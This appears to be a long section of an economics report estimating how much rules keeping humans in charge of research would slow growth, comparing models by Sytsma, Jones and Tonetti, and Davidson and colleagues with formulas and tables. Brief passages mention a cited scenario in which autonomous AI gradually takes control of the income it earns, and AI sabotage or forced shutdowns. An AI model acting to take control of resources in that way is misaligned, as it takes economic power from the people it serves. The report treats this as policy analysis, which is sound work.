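where β is the strength of diminishing returns. With 90% of production automated and β at 3.1, machines would have to do only 31% of research tasks (0.1 × 3.1). People could keep more than two thirds of research, including the choice of questions, and growth would still explode. This depends on a generous assumption, however. The elasticity of substitution between tasks in the extension is one, so machines can partly make up for scarce human work. With a lower elasticity, the tasks left to people could hold everything back.

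Past growth also suggests that ordinary work is important. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that research and development accounted for only about 20% of the growth in US output per hour since 1988. Private and public research each contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year, out of total growth of 1.9 points. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so there is much more ordinary work to automate.

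That record comes from a period when the number of researchers grew slowly, so it can't show what 200 times as many would achieve. Epoch AI itself accepts that a technology able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. A rule limited to research could therefore still reduce growth substantially, even if most of Agent World's advantage comes from outside research.

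### A weak Tool World

Tool World's extra growth of 0.2 points a year is partly a result of Sytsma's assumption that AI tools help only researchers. Accountants and nurses benefit from AI only through new discoveries, although the studies behind the range for t include ordinary jobs. If AI tools raised every worker's output by 15%, total output would rise by about 10% in the same production function, before any extra investment. That is three times Tool World's entire gain by 2045.

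Even the research gain looks small. In the earlier example, a 50% assistant left productivity about 9% higher after 20 years. The middle of Sytsma's range is also 50%, but Tool World's economy ends up only 3% larger than the one without AI. This may be partly because Sytsma sets productivity growth in 2025 to its observed rate, which already includes any help researchers got from AI.

These choices widen the gap, but probably not by much. Doubling or tripling Tool World's gain would add only a few tenths of a percentage point to its annual growth. Tools that kept improving or a direction rule could matter more.

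### Diminishing returns that are too mild

Sytsma's treatment of diminishing returns favours Agent World much more. Sytsma sets the relevant exponent at 0.45, citing Bloom and colleagues. In the notation used earlier, this means a β of 0.55 according to Sytsma's equation, or 0.45 according to the explanation beside it. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β above 3 for the whole economy. Among the fields in their working paper, only computer chips and one of the two measures for cotton have an estimated β as low as Sytsma's.

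The value of β makes a large difference when research effort grows a lot. If effort rises 200-fold, as in the example above, and productivity growth starts at 0.9% a year, productivity after ten years would be nearly 80 times its starting level with β at 0.55, but only 3.7 times with β at 3.1. Tool World's research effort is at most 90% higher than that of human researchers alone, so a higher β would reduce its growth much less. Using the published estimate for the whole economy would therefore shrink the gap between the two scenarios, perhaps by a lot.

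The model allows the exponent to shift by up to 0.03 as agents take over research, because they might organise themselves better than people or get in each other's way. Sytsma found that a shift of 0.01 changes the growth gap by nearly one point, and by up to three points near the ends of the range. The estimate from Bloom and colleagues differs from 0.45 by more than 2.5.

### Safe agents and a smooth transition

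Sytsma assumes that Agent World's agents are safe and reliably do what people want. The assumption, which Sytsma describes as unproven, is meant to find the upper limit of the economic benefit. It widens the gap, because accidents, sabotage or forced shutdowns would reduce Agent World's output. Since the 3.8 points depend on this assumption, they are not evidence that agents are safe enough to use.

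The model counts all output as a benefit to people, whoever receives it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a future in which autonomous AI gradually takes control of the income it earns. Growth speeds up, but people get a shrinking share of the economy. In that future, a planner who cared only about human incomes would find Agent World much less attractive than Sytsma's thresholds imply.

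Several other simplifications favor Agent World. Each agent is worth at least one person from the start, although Sytsma accepts that existing systems may not be. Workers who lose their jobs move smoothly into other roles. Electricity supply has no separate limit, even in runs with billions of agents. The end date works against Agent World, because in many runs its growth is fastest when the simulation stops.

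### Agents as perfect substitutes for people

The assumption that matters most for human-directed research is that agents and people are perfect substitutes. One person and 99 equally productive agents count as 100 workers in production, and research works the same way. In the model, no experiment waits for a person's approval, and no task requires a person.

The result changes greatly if human and AI work are complements. If the two have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of one half, the value Korinek and Suh use between tasks in their main simulations, increasing the number of agents from one to 99 per person slightly less than doubles the effective amount of labour. With perfect substitutes, the same increase raises it 50-fold. Sytsma acknowledges that complementarity would make Agent World grow much more slowly, because the human workforce would limit it as it limits Tool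 World, and cites studies finding that current AI complements human labour.

Physical capital could become a bottleneck too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that once production no longer needs human thought, a shortage of machines and buildings will limit it instead. In Sytsma's production function, 100 times as much labour with the same buildings and machines produces 20 times as much output. This is more plausible because Sytsma counts the agents' chips and robots as labour, but a factory with 100 times as many robots would still need more floor space.

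## The Jones and Tonetti model, in which hard-to-automate tasks limit growth

In the RAND model, an AI agent can replace a person in any task, which is the main reason for the wide gap in growth. If research needs human and AI work together, a rule that keeps people in charge reduces growth much less at first. People would slow research at many points even without the rule, so reserving a few more tasks for them makes little difference. The loss grows as AI gets better at the other tasks.

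### Automating the production of ideas

In the model by Aghion and colleagues described earlier, automating some research tasks speeds up research, but automating all of them can make growth explosive, because the economy uses its output to build machines that produce ideas, and the ideas raise output further. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, explosive growth requires machines to do every task, so a law reserving a single essential research task for humans would be enough to prevent it. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, which rests on different assumptions, partial automation can produce explosive growth.

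Some limits would hold back AI researchers too, so a rule keeping humans in charge would sacrifice less growth. New ideas may get harder to find however clever the researcher is, because cleverness doesn't add to the supply of ideas to be discovered. Physical laws also limit some technologies. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while thermodynamics has kept the efficiency gains of power plants modest.

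Aghion and colleagues also describe how a human step could slow innovation by more than the time it takes. Suppose every invention needs a machine step and then a human step. If AI speeds up the machine step, rivals replace each invention sooner, so a company that pays for the human step has less time to profit from the invention. In the extreme case, companies stop paying for human research and innovation tapers off. A rule that required a human step could have this effect unless a government or someone else paid for that step.

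### How much a reserved task slows research

With an elasticity of one half, a simple formula shows how the tasks left to people limit the whole:

**research speed = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ c)**

Here s is the weight of the tasks left to people, c is how many times better AI is than people at the other tasks, and a speed of 1 is the speed of research without AI. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. The ten-week project described earlier had an s of 0.2 and a c of 8, which gives a speed of 3.3 and shortens the project to three weeks.

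Suppose AI could do all but 5% of research tasks, and a law reserved 10% for people. The table compares the cases with and without the law as AI improves.

| How many times better AI is (c) | Speed with 10% reserved | Speed with 5% left to people | Loss | Loss if researchers can switch tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 8% | 7% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 24% | 17% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 45% | 42% |
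| 1,000 | 9.9 | 19.6 | 50% | 61% |
| No limit | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% |

When AI is only three times better than people, its tasks still take most of the time, so the law makes little difference. When AI is 1,000 times better, the tasks done by people take nearly all the time, and doubling their share of the tasks halves the speed. If AI could not do the reserved 10% anyway, the law does not slow the work at any level of c.

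The formula assumes that the number of people working on each task stays the same. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, instead lets a laboratory shift its budget to the tasks that are holding it back. If ten researchers each do a tenth of the work and AI takes over nine tenths, all ten can work on what remains. With an elasticity of one half, the formula becomes:

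**research speed = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ √c)²**

The maximum speed is then 100 if the law reserves 10% for people and 400 if only 5% is left to them. The law can therefore cut the possible speed by three quarters, even though research under the law is ten times faster than the first formula allows. Which formula fits better depends on the task, because ten people can direct ten projects at once but can't make a single decision ten times faster than one person.

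A lower elasticity reduces both the gains from AI and the loss from the law. If the elasticity is 0.3 and people stay on their old tasks, the maximum speed is only 2.7 with the law and 3.6 without it, so the law reduces speed by at most 26%.

A given percentage loss in research speed also reduces income by a smaller percentage. If research effort were permanently half of what it could have been, the economy would eventually grow at the same rate, but productivity would be about 20% lower (2^(−1/3.1) ≈ 0.80). This holds only if AI stops taking over new tasks. If, without humans in charge, AI would have gone on to do 99% of research and then all of it, the loss would keep growing.

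### The task model and the US record

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate how much automation has contributed to growth and use the results to simulate the future. They model the economy as a large set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Within each task, a firm uses either machines or people, whichever is cheaper.

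In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches just when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving at the task and people do not. For example, they suggest that a college graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than one in 1950.

This leads to a simple way of dividing up past growth:

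**productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × how much faster machines improve than people**

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that isn't automation. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of at most −0.1% a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital earned 35% of income. Together, these figures give the observed productivity growth of about 1.2% a year.

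Jones and Tonetti then calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. When machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the tasks that people still do soon limit growth.

This is the closest historical parallel to an assist-only rule, although it covers the whole economy and not just research. The loss would also have started small. Growth would have been about 0.4 percentage points a year lower after ten years and 0.9 points lower after 30, according to the formula that Jones and Tonetti use for single industries.

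In Jones and Tonetti's model, freezing automation in the computer industry in 1987 lowers its productivity growth by 2.5 percentage points a year. That is only 20% of the industry's 12.8% growth, but it is a larger loss in percentage points than in any other industry they studied. In a fast-moving field, even a proportionally small loss of growth can leave a company far behind its rivals.

The accounting depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation actually happened at half that rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result largely disappears.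 The figures have also changed between versions. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk in February 2026, reports that Jones and Tonetti then attributed around half of past growth to automation.

The low elasticity has better support. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share of income should have risen as they became cheaper and more powerful. Instead, it fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour also find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because those studies include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

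### What happens when research automates itself

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti make automation depend on research. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. They set β to 3, close to the 3.1 used earlier. New ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. As machines improve and wages rise, firms give more tasks to machines, output grows faster, and the extra output pays for more research.

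Jones and Tonetti simulate two paths. On the slow path, machines improve as they have since 1950, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. On the fast path, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive, with income reaching infinity before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

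The numbers are still changing. On the slow path, Charles Jones's February 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, put income 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March version of the paper gives 3% and 13%, and Jones's May slides give 4% and 15%. The May slides also raise growth on the fast path to 13% by 2040.

The slow path comes close to explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop between research and automation in a single number, and growth explodes when it is one or more. It is 0.95 on the slow path and 2.06 on the fast one. If the population grows 1% a year, a strength of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19% a year, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that income is only 13% above trend in 2060. A strength of 0.90 would imply long-run growth of 9%, so long-run growth in this model depends on small differences in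 strength that nobody can measure well.

For both paths, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy that eventually automates every task with one in which people always do 3% of them. Growth in the second economy eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. A law that permanently reserved essential tasks for people would turn the first economy into the second.

On the slow path, the two economies are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so the law would cause almost no loss in that time. On the fast path, they diverge before 2060 and the loss becomes enormous.

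The model's 3% includes tasks in factories, offices and hospitals as well as in research. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. Like Sytsma, they therefore can't isolate the effect of a rule for research alone, which would probably be smaller.

### Comparing a small loss with the risk

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), an essay based partly on this model, Charles Jones counts choosing the question among the remaining weak links. Computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He expects growth to accelerate substantially only once machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

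He also argues that weak links can bring the dangers of AI forward while delaying its benefits. Making an economy much richer requires improving nearly every link in the chain, but an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering could help somebody hack the financial system long before it had much effect on growth. If that is right, restrictions are most worthwhile in the early years, when they also reduce growth the least.

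Jones's May slides include a rough calculation of how much safety is worth. US policy values preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of output a year. On the slow path, giving up all the extra growth would reduce income by only 3% or 4% by 2040, so a rule that removed a 1% risk of catastrophe would be worthwhile.

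The answer is different on the fast path, where the May slides show income reaching about three times its trend by 2040. Giving up that gain would mean losing far more than 5% of output a year. The comparison also assumes that the rule removes the whole risk. Jones notes that his simple calculation leaves out how well safety measures work, and a rule in one country might not reduce the risk much if others kept building dangerous systems.

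### Where human direction would slow research most

Benjamin Jones, who wrote the earlier paper with Aghion and Charles Jones, models individual fields of research instead of the whole economy. In his model, the speed of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit the field as a whole.

He mostly uses an elasticity of one half, which is about the median of the estimates that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor made for hundreds of scientific and technological fields in an earlier study. But that study measured how different people's contributions combine, so it is less direct evidence about people working with AI.

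Labour accounts for about two thirds of US research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials make up the rest. If AI made that remaining third infinitely productive, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. If it could do this for only half of that third, because it can't replace telescopes or particle accelerators, the factor would be 1.44. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of the research tasks humans now do, progress would be four times as fast, and if they took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast.

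In this model, research could still progress about ten times faster if people kept 40% of their current research tasks and machines became 100 times better at the rest. If people kept 20%, the machines would need to be only about ten times better for the same speedup. A rule reserving some tasks for people might therefore allow very fast research by historical standards while still preventing most of what autonomous AI researchers could achieve.

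The loss depends heavily on the field. Benjamin Jones expects extremely capable AI to have its largest effect in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all tasks are cognitive. In drug development and particle physics, experiments make up much of the work, so even superhuman AI may speed up progress only modestly.

For example, suppose a law reserves for people 5% of all research tasks, which AI could otherwise have done. In drug development, experiments that AI cannot speed up might make up another 40%. With unlimited AI ability, the simple formula gives a speed of 2.2 with the law and 2.5 without it, a loss of 11%. In pure mathematics, people might be needed for only 1% of tasks without the law. The speed would then be 17 with the law and 100 without it, a loss of 83%. These shares are invented, but they show why the same rule could slow some fields far more than others. Measurements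 of AI-assisted research from 2026 give a better idea of the shares in real fields.

The economy as a whole would lose less than the worst-affected fields. People need food, housing, transport and health care as well as software, so rapid progress in software cannot make up for slow progress elsewhere. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", because slow tasks limit each field and slow fields limit the economy. A government concerned about average income might therefore accept losses in software research that a software company would not.

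### Is past automation a good guide to AI?

Critics object that these models extrapolate from slow automation in the past to a technology that works differently. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. The model fits decades of data well, but recent progress in AI may have changed the relationships it treats as fixed. For instance, AI might make research more productive by recombining earlier work or choosing more promising hypotheses.

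Coey also points out that the model has only one stock of ideas, which improves all machines together. But companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whichever tasks were holding them back. The model also can't represent AI research producing better AI researchers, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from any others. It is therefore of little use for estimating the effect of a limit on self-improvement.

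Both omissions lead to an underestimate of growth in the unrestricted economy, and so of the loss from a rule. If companies concentrated on automating the hardest tasks, the share left to people would shrink faster than in the past. But a task reserved by law would stay with people however much companies spent on automating it.

Another of Coey's suggestions, that AI could help people do their tasks better, favours human direction. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out because either a machine or a person does each task. For example, a researcher could use AI to summarise the evidence before approving an experiment. If this made people three times faster at the reserved 10% of tasks, the maximum research speed would rise from 10 to 30. The proportional loss from the law would still be half if AI gave people the same help without the law, but research would be much faster than in the original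 example.

A critic on the blog Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model's structure but expects faster growth, of at least 30% a year by 2040, because robots should be able to do general work about as well as people by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The critic also argues that the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks no longer matters once machines can do all the tasks that growth requires.

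A rule that keeps humans in charge would make the elasticity matter again, because the law would keep human work essential. The sooner the critic's forecast came true, the sooner such a rule would cause a large loss of growth.

Economists who expect slower change reply that earlier technologies did not raise the long-run growth rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet average US income has kept growing at about 2% a year. In the published version of his essay, Charles Jones calculates that even if AI replaced all cognitive labour, and with it half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by only 19%.

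That 19% depends heavily on the elasticity. It matches Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinitely productive machines if the elasticity is 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula implies that output would double. The calculation covers only the direct effect on production and leaves out any new ideas the AI would produce.

Jones also gives more specific examples of slow automation. Self-driving cars succeeded in a US government competition in 2005, but more than 20 years later they have still not replaced most drivers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. They do much more than read scans, and AI has not taken over the rest of the job.

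These examples are good evidence that AI can master one impressive task without transforming a whole occupation. They are weaker evidence about pure mathematics or software, where AI needs no vehicle or hospital and can do much of the remaining work itself. The historical case for a small loss is therefore most convincing for the economy as a whole and for fields that depend on physical experiments.

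Although Charles Jones expects change to be slow, he thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Benjamin Jones gives an example of how modest differences in growth accumulate. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be nearly 50 times today's level, instead of about 15 times.

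## The Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model, in which partial automation can be enough

On Jones and Tonetti's slow path, the tasks left to people keep growth close to its old rate for decades. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that much less automation could change this. In their main calibration, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks that people now do in each part of the economy. A rule that keeps humans in charge of research could prevent the explosion, delay it or make almost no difference, depending on which research it covers and whether the tasks it reserves for people can hold up all the others.

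### Two feedback loops

The model divides the economy into four activities. Software research makes AI programs more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI workers. Chip research gives more computing power for each dollar. General research improves all other technology, from crops to medicines, and production makes goods and services.

AI workers can do some of the tasks in all four. In the technological feedback loop, AI workers do software or chip research, which increases the number of AI workers that the economy can run, and the larger workforce does more research. In the economic feedback loop, AI workers in production and general research raise output, part of the extra output pays for more chips, and the chips run more AI workers.

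An economy without AI has a weaker version of the second loop. Extra output pays for more machines, but each new machine adds less than the last because the number of people to operate them doesn't rise. Growth therefore levels off. AI partly removes this limit, because extra output can then pay for more labour as well as more machines.

### The condition for explosive growth

Growth becomes explosive in the calibrated model when:

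**fS + 5 × fH + 0.53 × fA + fY > 1**

Each f is the share of people's current tasks that AI takes over. The letters stand for software research (S), chip or hardware research (H), general research (A) and production (Y).

The numbers measure how much each activity adds to the AI workforce. If AI does 80% of software research and the AI workforce grows by 1%, effort in software research rises by 0.8%. The model assumes that 1% more effort eventually makes software 1% more efficient, so the same chips can eventually run 0.8% more AI workers.

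Chip research has a weight of 5 because its diminishing returns have been weak. The β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chip density means that 1% more research effort eventually produces 5% better chips (1 ÷ 0.2). For general research, their β of 3.1 means that 1% more effort eventually improves technology by only 0.32%. Better technology also attracts investment in buildings and machines, which brings the effect on output to about 0.53% if labour earns 60% of income. In production, 1% more labour raises output by 1% once investment has caught up. Higher output then pays for proportionally more chips.

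If these effects add up to more than 1%, the loop returns more AI workers than it started with, so each round is bigger than the one before. If they add up to less, the rounds shrink and growth settles at a higher but steady rate.

The terms for general research and production have the same form as Korinek and Suh's condition, described earlier. The terms for software and chip research are new, and they supply 6 of the 7.53 points available.

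| Where AI takes over tasks | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| All four activities equally | 13% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software research only | About 100% |
| Production only | About 100% |
| General research only | Not enough even at 100% |

The first three thresholds are results from the paper, and the other two follow from the condition.

Growth would rise a long way before it reached the threshold. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate. Automating another five percentage points would make growth explosive, because each automated task strengthens the feedback. The column also says that automating a task in chip research matters about ten times as much as automating one in production. Under the condition, it matters five times as much, and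 the factor of ten is closer to the ratio between chip research and general research (5 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 9.4).

Because general research has a low weight, keeping people in charge of all biology, physics and materials research would remove at most 0.53 from the sum. A country that did this while automating AI research could still pass the threshold, though its science would be slower, as in the earlier models.

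### How much software research people would have to keep

In the paper's main simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other three activities. Output reaches infinity, which economists call a singularity, within about six years. If AI does only 80% of software research, the singularity takes about 16 years, so leaving a fifth of those tasks to people delays it by about ten years.

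Delay is the only one of the three measures of the growth penalty that still works here, because both the level and the growth rate of output become infinite.

If the three activities other than software research are each 5% automated, they contribute 0.33 to the sum (0.25 from chip research, 0.03 from general research and 0.05 from production). Growth then becomes explosive if software research contributes more than 0.67, so people must keep about a third of its tasks to prevent this.

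| Software research left to people | Sum | Years to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 6 |
| 10% | 1.23 | About 9 |
| 20% | 1.13 | 16 |
| 30% | 1.03 | About 75 |
| 33% | 1.00 | Never |

The dates for 10% and 30% are rough estimates, not simulation results. Each is two years divided by the amount by which the sum exceeds one, a formula that gives results close to both simulated dates. The estimates are consistent with a warning in the column that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity.

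Keeping the first tenth of tasks for people therefore delays the singularity by about three years, the second adds about seven years and the third about 60. A weak rule gives up little growth but causes little delay, while a slightly stronger one can make a very large difference.

A direction rule, under which people must choose the questions and approve the next steps, might reserve less than a third of the tasks for people. In the ten-week project described earlier, human decisions took two weeks, or a fifth of the time. If software research were similar, the rule would correspond to the 16-year case, so it would delay explosive growth but not prevent it. An assist-only rule would reserve far more than a third of the tasks and keep software research well below the threshold.

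### A rule that covers only AI research

The one-third share that people must keep depends on how much work AI does elsewhere. Chip research, general research and production have a combined weight of 6.53, so even modest automation in those areas brings the total most of the way to the threshold.

| Automation of everything except software research | Software research people must keep |
|---|---|
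| 0% | None |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 15% | 98% |
| 16% | Explosive even if people keep all of it |

Once AI does a little over 15% of the tasks in the other three activities, growth becomes explosive even if no software research is automated. A self-improvement limit that covered only the writing and training of AI systems would then slow growth but not stop it from becoming explosive. The limit might still be worthwhile for safety, since it would keep people involved in building the systems that could become dangerous.

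A limit that also covered chip research would be much more effective. If people did all software and chip research, AI could take over 65% (1 ÷ 1.53) of the tasks in general research and production before growth became explosive. The effect of a limit therefore depends on how it defines AI research. Chip designers already use ordinary design software, and a law aimed at AI systems that improve themselves might not cover chip research.

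Extending the rule to every kind of research would not help if AI still did most of the work. If people kept a fifth of the tasks in software, chip and general research, and AI did nothing in production, the sum would be 5.2, far above the threshold of one. To stay below the threshold, people would have to keep about 85% of all research tasks, which is closer to an assist-only rule than to human direction.

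### A fixed human share when tasks are bottlenecks

These results depend on an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, the same generous assumption as in Korinek and Suh's extension. If AI multiplies the work done on 80% of research tasks by 1,000, research speeds up about 250-fold (1,000 to the power 0.8), and it keeps speeding up as AI improves. With the elasticity of one half used earlier, the 20% of tasks left to humans would limit the speed-up to 25-fold, even if all researchers could move to those tasks.

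Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter. When the elasticity is below one, each additional AI worker adds less, so the feedback weakens as it proceeds. They find that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough to offset this.

A rule that permanently fixes the human share prevents exactly that. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a formula for the resulting limit in AI research:

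**maximum research speed = 1 ÷ s^(1/(1−σ))**

s is again the share of tasks left to people, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of 0.61, the maximum speed is about 17 if people keep a third of the tasks, 62 if they keep a fifth and 370 if they keep a tenth.

Research could therefore speed up greatly under the rule, but the acceleration would not sustain itself. Suppose human researchers alone could make AI software three times as efficient in a year, and a rule reserves a fifth of their tasks. Suppose also that research immediately reaches its maximum of 62 times the human-only speed, and that the return on software research is one, as in the main calibration. Efficiency would then rise by the same absolute amount each year, reaching 125 times its starting level after one year, 249 times after two and about 1,240 times after ten. The first doubling would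 take about three days, but doubling from the year-five level would take another five years.

The human share has to fall for growth to keep accelerating. At an elasticity of 0.61, the share must fall by at least 24% each time the total research done so far doubles, for example from 20% to about 15%. Tadepalli estimates that it has been falling much faster, by about 60% with each doubling.

That estimate starts from tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system can complete half the time. Tadepalli combines the growth of this length with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. This assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than some limit and none longer, but choosing a research question may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. Tadepalli also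 treats 96 test tasks as a guide to all AI research, which is a big assumption.

In the version of the model with an elasticity of one, reserving a fifth of software research for humans delays the singularity by ten years. In the version with bottlenecks, it prevents software research from driving an explosion at all, however good AI becomes at the other four fifths. The eventual loss of growth is then much larger, if automation would otherwise have continued. Other activities could still drive an explosion if AI kept taking over their tasks, so a rule covering only software research might not prevent one.

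### Limits to how many researchers can work at once

AI researchers may be less valuable in very large numbers than the model assumes. Standard models account for crowding by raising research effort to the power λ described earlier. If λ is one half, a million times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast, and another million-fold increase speeds it up by another factor of 1,000. These models therefore place no limit on how fast research can go on a given day.

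Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. A factory that makes robots could not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers joined it, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. Better tools raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once.

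AI research has two such constraints. Some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but do not make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. Copies of an AI system should be easier to coordinate than people, because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Trammell expects this easier coordination to raise the limit a great deal, but only once.

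The effect on growth depends on how fast the tools improve. If the tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, growth explodes more slowly. If they improve more slowly still, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has yet measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem to find out when extra agents stop helping.

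Limits of this kind reduce the growth lost by keeping humans in charge. Suppose a company can run a million AI researchers, but its tools let only 10,000 of them do useful work on a problem. A rule capping the number at 10,000 would make no difference. But if people could keep track of only 1,000 AI researchers, a rule requiring human direction would cut useful effort by nine tenths.

Human approval also sets a minimum time for each round of improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that AI progress cannot reach a singularity unless the time needed to go round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes half as long to develop, starting with six months. The generations take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, so an infinite number of them would take 12 months in total. If human review makes every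 generation take at least a month, only four are finished in the first year.

After two years, however, there have been 16 generations, and AI is about 65,000 times as capable. A minimum review time rules out a mathematical singularity but allows progress far faster than society could easily handle. Ord notes that researchers in this field generally expect the models to fail before real quantities become infinite. The six-year and 16-year dates are therefore best read as rough indications of when growth would become extremely fast.

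Two further criticisms concern the quality of AI researchers. Tadepalli objects that standard models assume enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading scientists. If this assumption is wrong, large numbers of mediocre AI researchers are worth less than the models suggest. Ord points out that Davidson and colleagues model AI becoming cheaper to run but not more intelligent. Developers could improve both cost and intelligence, so progress might be faster than the model predicts.

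### Weak points in the calibration

The return on software research is the most uncertain of the numbers that matter for a rule about AI development. Davidson and colleagues set it at one, the level at which software research alone can just sustain its own growth. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 by dividing the growth of software efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also puts the return at about one, again from weak data.

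The table leaves the rest of the condition unchanged, with 5% automation outside software research. The returns for chess and language models are earlier estimates that Tadepalli collected.

| Return on software research | Source of the estimate | Software research people must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Low end of Tadepalli's range | None |
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 19% |
| 1.00 | Davidson and colleagues | 33% |
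| 1.07 | Tadepalli's central estimate | 37% |
| 1.89 | Language models | 64% |
| 2.52 | High end of Tadepalli's range | 73% |

At the low end, preventing explosive growth would not require a rule for software research, because even full automation would leave the sum at 0.78. At the high end, people would have to do nearly three quarters of the work to prevent it.

Most of this uncertainty comes from measuring efficiency. According to one of the four sources that Tadepalli combines, most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as AI systems get larger. Without those changes, efficiency rose only about 2.6-fold over the period. That would put the return at about 0.1 and suggest that better software depends heavily on more computing power. Counting only staff as research effort causes another problem, because companies also ran many more experiments as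 they bought more chips. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from those chips.

The dates also depend on unrealistic rates of investment. Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to recent trends in AI, and according to their column the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Six more years at that rate would make the stock about 1,250 times as large. Even if computing power became about five times cheaper over that time, in line with the estimate cited in the discussion of RAND's model, annual spending would have to rise about 240-fold. US investment in data centres and related equipment, now 1.4% of output, would then be more than three times the country's current output.

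Explosive growth could eventually pay for that, but much of the spending would have to come first. Lower investment would delay the dates but would not change the thresholds, which require only that the economy keeps investing the same share of its output.

The weight of 5 on chip research deserves as much scepticism, because it accounts for two thirds of the total. The underlying estimate may attribute to chip research some advances made in other industries. New chips also need factories that take years to build, so a better design does not immediately produce more AI workers. If the weight were 1 instead of 5, the threshold for equal automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 28%. With 5% automation elsewhere, people would need to keep only 13% of software research to stay below the threshold. A rule confined to software research would also work for longer, because AI would have to take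 over about 40% of all other tasks, instead of 15%, before growth became explosive with no software research automated.

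## How much human direction slows research at AI companies and in mathematics

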